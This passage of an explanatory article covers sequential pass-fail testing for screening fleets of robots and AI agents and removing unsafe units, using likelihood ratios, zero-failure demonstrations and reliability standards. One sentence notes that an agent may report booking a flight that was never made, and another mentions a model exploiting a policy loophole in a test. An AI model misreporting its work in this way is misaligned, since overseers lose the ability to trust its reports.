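# Screening a fleet of AI or robotic systems: sequential testing and removal of unsafe units

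## Screening a fleet by repeated pass-fail trials

Fleet screening means repeatedly testing every robot or AI agent in a group, scoring each test as a pass or a failure, and withdrawing the ones that fail too often. Because operators cannot observe a machine's reliability directly, they must decide from the test results alone which machines to withdraw and how long to keep testing the others. The mathematics for this comes from sequential analysis, a branch of statistics that began in American wartime research in the 1940s.

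Suppose an operator has 1,000 delivery robots, each with its own chance of failing a delivery, which the operator does not know. If these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.20 and the operator will tolerate at most one failure in ten, about 500 of the robots are too unreliable to keep. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) simulated a fleet with the same make-up, described by success rates from 0.8 to 1.

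Real fleets have reached this size. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April that Starship Technologies had more than 3,000 sidewalk robots and had completed over 10 million deliveries, and Serve Robotics has announced a fleet of more than 2,000. Starship's total is roughly 3,300 deliveries for each robot then in service, though retired robots presumably made some of them, so a few hundred scored trials per robot is realistic. Starship's fleet may have changed since, because Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would wind down its operations on US university campuses. The limit of one failure in ten serves only to keep the arithmetic simple, and an operator would want a far lower limit for failures that could injure someone.

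### What the operator is trying to do

A unit is one system that the operator can test and remove on its own, such as a single robot. A trial is one scored use of a unit. A unit's failure rate, p, is its chance of failing a trial. The requirement, µ, is the highest failure rate at which a unit still counts as safe, which is 0.10 here.

The operator wants to remove every unsafe unit and keep most of the safe ones, while running as few trials as possible on unsafe units. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of trials run on unsafe units the exposure. It includes the trials that these units pass, because every trial of an unsafe unit carries an unacceptable risk. For example, a robot with a failure rate of 0.20 that makes 30 deliveries before its removal adds 30 to the exposure, even though it probably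 failed only about six of them.

No operator can promise to keep every safe unit, because a robot with a failure rate of 0.099 is safe and one with 0.101 is not, yet their records will look alike for a very long time. Castellano and colleagues therefore introduce a slack, ε, and protect only the units whose failure rate is at most µ − ε. With a slack of 0.05, these are the robots that fail at most one delivery in twenty. The false-removal tolerance, α, is the largest chance the operator will accept of removing such a unit, however long testing continues; here it is 0.10.

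In the fleet of 1,000, about 250 robots have failure rates of 0.05 or less, and on average at least 225 of them should stay. The conservation ratio is the share of these robots still in the fleet at any time. About 250 more have failure rates between 0.05 and 0.10. These gap units meet the requirement but are not protected from removal, and the operator may lose many of them.

### One trial says little

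Suppose the operator gives every robot one trial. About 100 fail, and roughly 75 of those are unsafe, so a failure is some evidence that a robot is unsafe. A pass is hardly any evidence that a robot is safe, because about 425 of the 900 robots that pass are unsafe. That is 47 percent, compared with 50 percent of the whole fleet before the trial. Removing the 100 that failed would leave 85 percent of the unsafe robots in service.

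Waiting for each bad robot to fail once does not solve the problem either, since good robots also fail. A good robot with a failure rate of 0.05 has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in twenty deliveries. A bad robot with a failure rate of 0.20 has an 11 percent chance of completing its first ten deliveries without a failure.

The operator can make two errors, removing a safe unit or keeping an unsafe one. The first loses a working robot and the second puts the public at risk, so the operator need not tolerate them equally. Manufacturers have long distinguished the same two errors when they inspect goods. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the chance of rejecting good material the producer's risk and the chance of accepting bad material the consumer's risk. Typical values for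 each range from 0.2 down to 0.01. In a fleet, an unsafe robot that passes this week's trials may be removed next week, so the risk to the public also depends on how many deliveries it makes before then.

### Why inspecting a sample is not enough

Acceptance sampling, the classic use of pass-fail testing in industry, is a way to judge a whole batch rather than each item in it. An inspector draws some items at random from the batch, counts the defective ones, and accepts or rejects the batch based on that count. Under the simplest kind of plan that NIST describes, the inspector chooses a sample size n and a limit c in advance, and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than c defectives. Each item is either defective or sound, so the inspector needs to check it only once. The unknown quantity is the share of defectives in the batch.

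A delivery robot has a failure rate rather than being simply defective or sound, and one trial reveals little about that rate. If the operator picked 50 robots at random and tested each once, about five would fail, since the fleet's average failure rate is 0.10. That result would be equally likely whether every robot had a failure rate of exactly 0.10 or half never failed and half failed one time in five. One trial per robot can measure the fleet's average but not how the robots differ, which is what the operator needs to know. Screening therefore tests each robot many times and judges it on its own record.

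The same statistics can be used to judge a single item or the entire lot it came from. In *Sequential Testing*, a US Army report on endurance tests for vehicles and their parts, Schmuhl notes that a rejection can apply to either.

### Weighing a record

The likelihood ratio compares how well two failure rates explain a record. It is the probability of the record at the first rate divided by its probability at the second. Here the first rate is 0.10, the requirement, and the second is 0.05, the requirement minus the slack. A failure is twice as probable at 0.10 as at 0.05, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 2. A pass has a probability of 0.90 at the first rate and 0.95 at the second, so each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.

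A robot that fails three of twenty deliveries has a likelihood ratio of 2³ × 0.947¹⁷, or about 3.2, so its record is about 3.2 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.10 as at 0.05. If it had failed only once in twenty, the ratio would be 0.72, which slightly favors 0.05. About thirteen passes cancel one failure. A ratio of 3.2 does not make the robot 3.2 times as likely to be unsafe as safe, because that also depends on the proportion of unsafe robots in the fleet before testing.

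The US Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center gives a similar calculation in a 2005 guide. Ten devices each run for 20 hours, and four fail. The likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.181 against one of 0.095 is 7.23, just enough to end the test with a rejection. Because each trial used a different device, the result applies to the whole type. If all ten trials had used one device, the calculation would be the same, but the result would apply only to that device.

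Sums are easier to track than products, so the usual practice is to take the logarithm of the ratio. The result is the unit's evidence score, Λ. For a unit with k failures in n trials,

Λ = k ln(µ / (µ − ε)) + (n − k) ln((1 − µ) / (1 − µ + ε)).

In the example, each failure adds 0.693 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.054. The operator removes a unit once its score is high enough.

The factors can be multiplied together only if a unit's trials are independent and its failure rate stays constant, as Castellano and colleagues assume throughout. Trials are independent if, for a robot with a known failure rate, the result of one delivery does not help predict the next. The failure rate is constant if the robot neither wears out nor improves. Rain that spoils a whole afternoon's deliveries would violate independence, and a wheel bearing that wears down would change the failure rate.

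### How quickly evidence accumulates

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average evidence per trial when the first of the two rates is the true one. To compute it, weight the change in score from each outcome by how often that outcome occurs:

kl(µ, µ − ε) = µ ln(µ / (µ − ε)) + (1 − µ) ln((1 − µ) / (1 − µ + ε)).

For rates of 0.10 and 0.05, this is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.0207. A likelihood ratio of ten to one corresponds to a score of ln 10, about 2.30, so a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.10 needs at least 2.30/0.0207 ≈ 111 trials on average to reach that score. The true average is somewhat higher because the last failure usually takes the score above 2.30.

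Robots that fail more often reach the point of removal sooner. At a failure rate of 0.20, the score rises by 0.095 per trial, and reaching a ratio of ten to one takes between 24 and 31 trials on average. At a failure rate of 0.05, the score falls by about 0.017 per trial, so a good robot tends to move further from removal the longer it works.

The divergence also quantifies the need for slack. The divergence between failure rates of 0.10 and 0.099 is only 0.0000056, so reaching evidence of ten to one would take more than 400,000 trials.

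### Deciding takes fewer trials than estimating

Measuring every robot's failure rate precisely before comparing it with the requirement would waste trials. By the standard formula, measuring a failure rate of 0.20 to within two percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,500 trials. For the same robot, the evidence that the rate is nearer 0.10 than 0.05 reaches ten to one in about 30. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different standards of confidence, but the precise measurement takes longer because it distinguishes rates such as 0.18 and 0.22, and the operator would remove the robot at either rate. The difference is smaller for robots close to the requirement. At a true rate of 0.10, the same precision takes about 860 trials, while reaching the ten-to-one ratio takes a little over 111.

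Schmuhl starts from the same difficulty, that no sample of reasonable size can determine an item's true average time between failures. The Army's method therefore tests the item's record against two chosen values for that average, one high and one low.

Castellano and colleagues also contrast safety screening with the search for the best option, which is usually studied as a multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. To keep finding the best machine, the gambler has to return repeatedly to inferior ones, and the number of plays on them grows without limit. In safety screening, a removed unit gets no further trials, so the expected exposure stays below a fixed ceiling even if testing never ends. The contrast is fair, but part of it comes from the slack allowed in screening. A gambler content with a machine within some fixed margin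 of the best could also stop after a finite number of plays.

The number of trials needed to identify a bad unit varies so much that no fixed quota suits them all. A quota of 100 would be too small for many robots whose performance is close to the requirement, while a robot that fails half its deliveries would make dozens more after the results had clearly shown it was bad. RAC advises stopping as soon as the results are clearly good or clearly bad, and continuing only while they are ambiguous.

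In one of Schmuhl's examples, a sequential test has to decide whether an item averages 500 hours between failures or only 320, with a 20 percent risk of error each way. The item fails after 400, 1,000, 1,200 and 2,400 hours, and is repaired or replaced each time. By about 2,820 hours, it has gone long enough without a fifth failure for the tester to accept it, which is less than half the plan's maximum of 5,840 hours. Items between the two values are expected to take longest to test. The expected time is about 3,840 hours for an item that averages near 400 hours between failures, compared with about 3,090 for one that averages 320 and 3,590 for one that averages 500.

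### From Wald to fleets of machines

Abraham Wald developed this way of testing as a member of the Statistical Research Group, which worked for the US war effort at Columbia University. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes the recollections of the group's director, W. Allen Wallis. The founding paper is Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His companion article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator can set the risk of each wrong choice.

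Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among all tests between two given values with the same error risks, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average. This result holds only when the true rate is one of the two values, and most robots in a fleet will have some other rate.

Wald's test ends with a decision between two hypotheses. In 2020 Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada adapted it to a whole set of machines. Their version removes machines found to be unsafe but never classifies one as safe, so testing continues indefinitely on the machines that remain.

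The extended version, written with Hancheng Min, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023. It restates the problem in terms of failure rates and no longer requires the operator to pick the next unit to test with equal probability from those that remain. It also extends the analysis from separate machines to chains of decisions, in which an unsafe action may cause harm only several steps later. Juan Andres Bazerque, who led the research with Enrique Mallada, told the University of Pittsburgh in *Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (2023) that learning safe policies is "fundamentally different from learning optimal policies" and can be done separately.

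## Deciding what counts as a unit, a trial and a failure

A robot's evidence score depends only on its record of passes and failures. Before the first trial, the operator chooses what counts as a unit with its own record, how much use counts as one trial, and which outcomes count as failures. Whether a high score means the robot is dangerous depends on these choices.

### What a removal removes

The right unit for a fleet of delivery robots depends on the kind of fault. For a bent axle or a loose camera, it is the physical machine, identified by its serial number. For a software fault, the unit should be the software version, and removing it means putting every robot back on an earlier one. Suppose all 1,000 robots run the same navigation program and that program misjudges curbs. If the operator treats each machine as the unit, it will withdraw robots one at a time, as each happens to fail,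 and every replacement will have the same fault.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines an AI agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a language model with its version and settings, and the control logic that links them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats the model and the software around it as a single thing to test. A thousand copies of one configuration are therefore one unit. Withdrawing a single copy would achieve nothing, and the operator can combine the trials of all the copies in one record. Copies that build up their own memories may come to behave differently, so they need separate records.

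Changing any part of the configuration creates a new unit. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93 percent of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without notice. The failure rate has risen from 0.07 to 0.29, so if the highest acceptable rate is 0.10, an unsafe unit has replaced a safe one under the same name. A record of 300 tickets before the update and 100 after it would show about 50 failures, a rate of 0.125, which is wrong for both versions. The operator should start a new record at each change, though if updates are frequent, no record may grow long enough to show whether a unit meets the requirement.

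Robots combine both problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on AI that acts through machines, defines the unit to validate as a compatible configuration of model, controller, firmware and hardware, along with each robot's own calibration. An improved fleet average can hide a fault in one hardware revision. Suppose every robot fails 8 percent of its deliveries before an update. Afterwards, 900 robots fail 5 percent, while 100 with an older camera fail 20 percent. The average failure rate has fallen to 6.5 percent, but those 100 robots now fail at twice the permitted rate of 10 percent.

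Recording the serial number and software version with every trial lets the operator sort failures by either one before deciding what to withdraw. *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for robot-learning laboratories, goes further and links each trial to the control policy, its training data, the task definition and the robot's profile.

### A task, an hour or a mile

A trial needs a clear beginning and end and must produce a single result, as a whole delivery does. An hour or a mile suits work with no natural end, such as patrolling, and also accounts for jobs of different lengths. If a robot fails on average once in 20 miles, at a steady rate, its chance of failing is 1 − e^(−1/20), or 4.9 percent, on a one-mile delivery and 13.9 percent on a three-mile delivery. The same robot would qualify for protection from removal on short routes and exceed the failure limit on long ones, so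 an operator who counts deliveries should give every robot a similar mix of routes.

Scoring each step of a delivery separately would turn 20 deliveries of 50 steps into 1,000 results, but it would measure the failure rate per step rather than per task. *Physical AI* calculates that if 50 independent steps each succeed 98 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The task therefore fails about 64 percent of the time, even though the step failure rate of 0.02 is well below 0.10. To keep the task failure rate to 0.10, each step could fail only about 0.2 percent of the time.

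Recovering from failed steps raises the task's success rate. If the robot detects 90 percent of its failed steps and repairs 80 percent of the ones it detects, each step effectively succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9944, and the task succeeds about 76 percent of the time.

Steps within a task are also not independent, because a camera that is misaligned at the third step is still misaligned at the fourth. A thousand such steps therefore carry much less information than a thousand separate deliveries. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software agents, says that multiplying the success rates of the steps gives an upper bound on task success in practice, since errors are often correlated and can cascade. This is true of cascades but not of every kind of correlation. If 2 percent of deliveries went wrong at every step and the rest at none, each step would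 still have a failure rate of 0.02, but 98 percent of deliveries would succeed, which is more than the multiplied figure. Because that figure can be too high or too low, there is good reason to score the whole task directly.

Evaluators also need a rule for retries. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0 percent of first attempts and on 86.7 percent of tasks within three attempts. Its failure rate is 50.0 percent if a trial is one attempt and 13.3 percent if a trial is up to three. If the first attempt can hurt someone, the trial has to be that attempt alone.

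### Drawing trials from the conditions of use

A robot's failure rate depends on the mix of conditions it works in. Suppose a robot fails 4 percent of its deliveries in dry weather and 20 percent in rain, and it rains during 30 percent of deliveries. Its failure rate in use is 8.8 percent, which meets the requirement. Testing only on dry days would give 4 percent, and splitting tests evenly between dry and wet days would give 12 percent. The simplest way to avoid this bias is to score real deliveries, or a random sample of them. Tests that concentrate on hard conditions are good for finding faults, but the operator must weight their results by how often those conditions occur before comparing them with µ.

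The choice of test conditions can greatly change the measured success rate. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a scripted controller on a simulated robot arm. It succeeded in 33.3 percent of 10,000 runs with conditions spread evenly over the whole range, and in 63.9 percent of another 10,000 runs concentrated where success and failure were both common. Either figure applies to a particular factory only if that factory has the same mix of objects and obstacles as the runs that produced it.

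Kim also reports that one trained robot model succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 in another, and reads this as proof that benchmark scores do not predict readiness for industry. The zero may instead reflect a fault in the test. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, the task itself is usually broken. All seven learned models that Kim tested scored zero on those 68 scenarios, which makes a mismatch between the models and the test setup at least plausible.

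For general-purpose agents, the mix of conditions is unsettled. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that classical reliability engineering assumes a defined failure, a known pattern of use and bounded operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these. An operator can supply them by narrowing the agent's job. If an agent only processes refunds for one airline, for example, the operator can sample its pattern of use from its logs.

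### Which outcomes count as failures

A failure can be a harmful event, a breached limit or an unfinished task. The operator ultimately cares about harmful events, but they are rare. Unfinished tasks are common, and most harm nobody. Breached limits, such as passing too close to a pedestrian, fall in between and are useful to the extent that they precede harm.

These definitions can disagree about a single trial. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity. The caller is genuine, so the task is complete and nobody suffers, but an impostor could use the same gap. The opposite also happens. Anthropic recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Whatever the definition, the scorer should check the result in the world.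 An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. (Judges also make scoring errors, which distort the record in their own way.)

Mixing harmless and dangerous failures in one count makes the rate useless as a measure of safety. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. The same thing can happen with two delivery robots:

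| Outcomes per 1,000 deliveries | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Late or unfinished | 118 | 30 |
| Speed or distance limit breached | 2 | 10 |
| Person struck | 0 | 4 |
| All failures | 120 | 44 |

On the combined count, Robot A has a failure rate of 0.12, so the operator removes it. Robot B's rate is 0.044, which is low enough for the test to protect it from removal, although it strikes someone once in 250 deliveries.

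Weighting failures by severity and adding them up does not fully solve this problem. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, a personal view, test engineer Kolhar (2026) criticizes a standard engineering score that multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a trivial one rated 1, 1 and 10.

The operator can avoid the problem by keeping a separate record for each level of severity, setting a requirement for each, and removing any unit that fails one of them. However, this increases wrongful removals. With three records and a false-removal tolerance of 0.10 for each, the operator could remove up to 30 percent of good robots. The operator therefore has to divide the tolerance among the records.

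### From a harm budget to a requirement

The requirement should come from the amount of harm the operator is prepared to accept. If H is the tolerated number of harmful events per year, N the number of trials per year, and h the chance that a failure leads to harm, then

µ = H / (N × h).

A fleet of 1,000 robots makes 3 million deliveries a year, 3,000 per robot, and has a budget of three injuries a year. If a failure means an injury, h is 1 and µ is one in a million, which is far too low to verify from one robot's record. If a failure means entering a road when cars have the right of way, and one such entry in 1,000 injures someone, µ is 0.001. The running requirement of 0.10 would allow 300,000 failures a year. That many would stay within the budget only if no more than one failure in 100,000 caused an injury, which is plausible for late parcels but for few other kinds of failure.

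The weak term is h, because it is usually a guess and may be higher for a robot that works beside a busy road. The formula also assumes that every robot in service meets the requirement, but unsafe robots do harm before they are removed, so part of the budget has to cover that harm. Because N is in the denominator, an operator who doubles the number of deliveries has to halve µ to keep the number of injuries the same.

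Older industries set their requirements using safety integrity levels, grades of assurance that rise with the risk. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the approximate failure rates for these levels. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, allows one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and one in 100 million hours at level 4. It has a second scale for equipment used infrequently, from one failure in ten uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. Robots that work all day belong on the hourly scale. If each delivery takes half an hour, one injury per million deliveries is one per 500,000 hours, which is stricter than level 1 but less strict than level 2.

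Carmakers choose the safety level by judging how badly a fault could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation gets the strictest level, about one failure in 100 million hours, if the driver cannot control the car. If control is easy, the level is about ten times more lenient. A robot with no human at hand to take control doesn't get this allowance. Lohn cautions that these levels cover more than tolerable failure rates, and that some standards reject numerical failure probabilities for software.

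### Measures and gates in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, robustness is whether performance survives changed conditions, predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how often and how badly the agent breaks constraints. They leave safety out of the overall average so that good scores on the other dimensions cannot hide rare disasters. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

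Whether an agent fails consistently matters to a fleet operator, and its failure rate does not show this. Two agents may each fail 40 percent of the time, but if one always fails the same tasks, the operator can keep it and bar it from those tasks. This would not work for the other if it fails unpredictably.

Recent proposals for robot policies, the programs that turn sensor readings into movements, use a deployment gate, a set of thresholds that a policy must meet before release. Kim's gate requires a grasp success rate of at least 0.92, no collisions, and drops in at most 3 percent of trials, plus limits on cycle time and missed grasps relative to a baseline. A policy must meet all five, so a fast policy that collides still fails. But over 68 independent scenarios, the size of Kim's test suite, a policy that collides in 1 percent of trials would still meet the no-collision threshold about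 half the time.

*ARC* (2026) proposes that a care-home robot should be eligible for provisional deployment only if it violates constraints in fewer than 15 percent of test scenarios involving residents. The test applies to the exact model version that the home will use. If real meals resembled the scenarios, a robot serving 40 residents could commit five violations per meal round and still meet that limit. Bhardwaj's gate for agents allows a third verdict, inconclusive, when there are too few trials to decide.

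### Robots without an accepted test protocol

Humanoid robots are already on sale, but there is no agreed way to measure how often they fail. Kolhar notes that one can be bought for $14,000, although no standardized protocol exists for testing it. The international safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that a proposed update to the ISO standard for personal-care robots sets no limits and proposes no test methods.

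China has moved furthest on standards for humanoid robots. Its market regulator approved six national standards this autumn, including one on environmental perception, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes methods for testing capabilities, with a target of 2028. The mandatory standards for mechanical and electrical safety are only project proposals, open for comment from December 3 to 9, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

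Until such methods exist, an operator of humanoids has to write the protocol. *Physical AI* recommends fixing in advance the goals, operating conditions, software versions, number of trials, permitted retries, human assistance and stopping rules, and keeping aborted tasks in the record. Two operators with different protocols could both report a failure rate of 0.05 for the same humanoid, but neither could safely rely on the other's figure.

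## Removing a unit at its first failure

Once the operator has settled what counts as a failure, the simplest removal rule is to withdraw a unit the first time it fails. The rule fits a requirement of zero, under which only a flawless unit, one that can never fail a trial, counts as safe. Castellano and colleagues call the procedure the Flawless Inspector:

1. List all K units as in service.
2. Choose one unit from the list and run one trial.
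3. If the unit fails, take it off the list for good. If it passes, leave it there.
4. Return to step 2.

An operator who removes each unit at its first failure needs no evidence score, slack or tolerance. The evidence-based test becomes this same rule when the slack equals the requirement.

### What the rule guarantees

A flawless unit never fails, so this rule never removes it, however long testing continues. The conservation ratio, counted over flawless units, is therefore always 1.

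Any other unit has a failure rate p above zero and will eventually fail. Let L be the average number of trials it lasts, including the one it fails. It always gets a first trial. It passes that trial with probability 1 − p, and because trials are independent, it then lasts L more on average. So L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p. A robot with a failure rate of 0.20 lasts five deliveries on average, and one with a rate of 0.001 lasts 1,000.

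The average exposure is therefore at most the sum of these lifetimes over the M unsafe units:

E[exposure] ≤ 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_M.

At any moment the average may be lower, since some unsafe units have not failed yet. Testing order does not affect the bound, because it changes when a unit gets its trials, not how many it can survive.

Nearly flawless units account for most of the sum. Three robots with failure rates of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.001 contribute 5, 20 and 1,000 trials, although each fails only once. Castellano and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 version that nobody can compute the bound in advance, because it depends on failure rates that the operator does not know.

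### How long it takes to find every unsafe unit

Suppose the operator picks each remaining unit with equal probability, and every unsafe unit has a failure rate of at least p_low. After i unsafe units have gone, M − i are left among K − i. The next trial removes one of them with probability at least p_low(M − i)/(K − i), so the average wait is at most (K − i)/((M − i)p_low) trials. Adding up the M waits gives a bound on the average total number of trials, T:

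E[T] ≤ [M + (K − M)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)] / p_low.

An operator may also favor some units, as long as each remaining unit gets at least a fraction λ of its equal share. The bound is then 1/λ times as large.

The 2023 paper gets this far correctly and then makes a slip. To simplify the formula, it replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M with ln(M + 1), as if the logarithm were the larger of the two. The sum is in fact larger. For M = 1 it is 1, while ln 2 is only 0.69. A safe replacement is 1 + ln M, which gives

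E[T] ≤ [M + (K − M)(1 + ln M)] / (λ p_low).

The error matters most when there are few unsafe units. If one robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.01 and the rest never fail, each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that robot and then a 1 in 100 chance of a failure. Finding it therefore takes 100,000 trials on average, or 100 per robot in the fleet. The printed formula gives an upper bound of about 69,300, which is below the true average, while the corrected formula gives exactly 100,000. With 500 unsafe robots among 1,000, the printed figure is only about 7 percent below the sum it was meant to exceed. The error doesn't change the conclusion that the average time is finite.

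Castellano and colleagues also give a limit that holds with a chosen probability, not just on average. With probability 1 − δ, the search ends within 1 + ln(1/δ) times the bound on the average, or about four times that bound for 95 percent. This version needs the same correction.

### The cost in good units

A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 deliveries has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 5 percent chance of completing a year's 3,000. The rule eventually removes every unit that isn't flawless, so a fleet with no flawless units ends up empty.

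In the running example, only about 50 of the 1,000 robots are still in service after 100 deliveries each. About 49 of them are good robots, with failure rates of 0.05 or less, but the operator wanted to keep at least 225 of the 250 good robots. After 1,000 deliveries each, only about five robots remain in the fleet. The benefit is that robots with failure rates above the required maximum of 0.10 make only about seven deliveries each before they are removed.

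The losses are so heavy because a robot's earlier passes don't count in its favor. A robot that completes 299 deliveries and fails the 300th is removed, although its record is about five million times as probable at a failure rate of 0.05 as at 0.10. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out a similar case for safety tests of AI models. When testing whether a model produces harmful output 1 percent of the time or 0.5 percent, a single harmful output in 520 trials is evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate.

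### What a run of passes demonstrates

Nothing tells the operator that the last unsafe unit has gone. All the robots still in service have clean records, and a zero-failure demonstration is a way to work out what such a record is worth. If a unit's failure rate were p₀, it would pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The tester chooses n large enough to make that probability at most 1 − C, where C is the desired confidence:

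n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p₀).

For a failure rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 298.07 passes, which PEX Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds up to 299. With 100 straight passes, confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent is only 63 percent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 passes for a failure rate of 10 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the number of passes needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

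The 95 percent is the probability that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would fail at least once in 299 trials. It is not the probability that a passing robot is safe, which depends on the fleet. In the running example, about 166 of the 1,000 robots would pass 29 deliveries in a row, and about seven of those would have failure rates above 0.10. If every robot in the fleet had a failure rate of 0.11, a few would still pass, and all of those would be unsafe. The demonstration also rejects many good robots, since only about 131 of the 250 best would pass.

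A clean record, like any measured failure rate, applies only to the mix of conditions tested. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

When an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a model's safeguards, adapting each attempt to the one before, Kaur considers them a single trial.

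### Licensing a reactor's protection software

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a zero-failure demonstration for software that served as the primary protection system of a nuclear reactor. The software had to shut the reactor down safely whenever sensor readings required it, and each such occasion is called a demand. The design required a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, which is fairly modest because the plant had other defenses, including a simple backup without software. The regulator based its licensing decision on qualitative grounds, and the utility volunteered the statistical test separately.

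The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. For 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, 4,603 are enough. If one failure occurs, testing can still reach the same confidence, but it takes 6,636 demands in total. At a true rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at most one failure in that many demands is 1 percent.

A software failure usually exposes a specific fault, which will cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Littlewood and Wright consider it reasonable for a regulator to refuse to license a safety-critical system with a known fault, even if its overall failure rate meets the requirement.

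Nuclear regulators still take a similar position. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common view of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. It requires plant operators to investigate every anomaly that verification reveals and to show, as far as reasonably practicable, that no remaining defect could disable a safety function. Operators must therefore explain any failure, even if the system has passed thousands of other tests. These requirements also apply to robots and AI used in nuclear plants.

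### Testing again after a repair

Suppose the developers try to fix the fault and want another attempt. They could treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This gives no credit for earlier passes, but it also ignores the earlier failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 passes the 4,603-demand test 1 percent of the time. If the repairs don't change that rate, the system still has a 63 percent chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

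Littlewood and Wright instead calculate how many demands the system must complete in total, given the number of failures so far. They assume that before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They compare two ways of stating the goal. The first is to be 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The second is to predict, with a probability of about 99 percent, that the system will handle its next 46 demands without a failure. They chose these numbers so that both goals require the same initial test, which is one demand shorter than the classical calculation requires.

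| Failures so far | Total demands for the failure-rate goal | Total demands for the prediction goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the failure-rate goal, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand must then complete another 5,635 without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on its 4,602nd demand, it needs only 2,033 more, so the next test is shorter than the original. Under the prediction goal, the next test is always longer than the original, and even a system that fails on its 4,602nd demand needs 4,627 more.

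After r failures in N demands, the chance of completing the next n₀ demands without a failure is roughly (N/(N + n₀))^(r + 1). One failure squares the fraction N/(N + n₀), so N has to roughly double to bring the chance back to what it was. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction goal for safety-critical systems, partly for this reason and partly because the people responsible for a plant want to know how it will perform.

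The exact totals depend on the starting assumption about failure rates. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor to state only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of several ranges. They then calculate the lowest chance of future failure-free operation consistent with those beliefs. More failures still lower that chance. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

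Littlewood and Wright's rules are cautious in that they give no credit for a repair. But the calculation assumes that a fix never makes the software worse, so the rules don't guard against botched repairs. A fleet operator who starts a new record after a repair still has good reason to demand a longer test because of the earlier failure.

### When one failure should be enough

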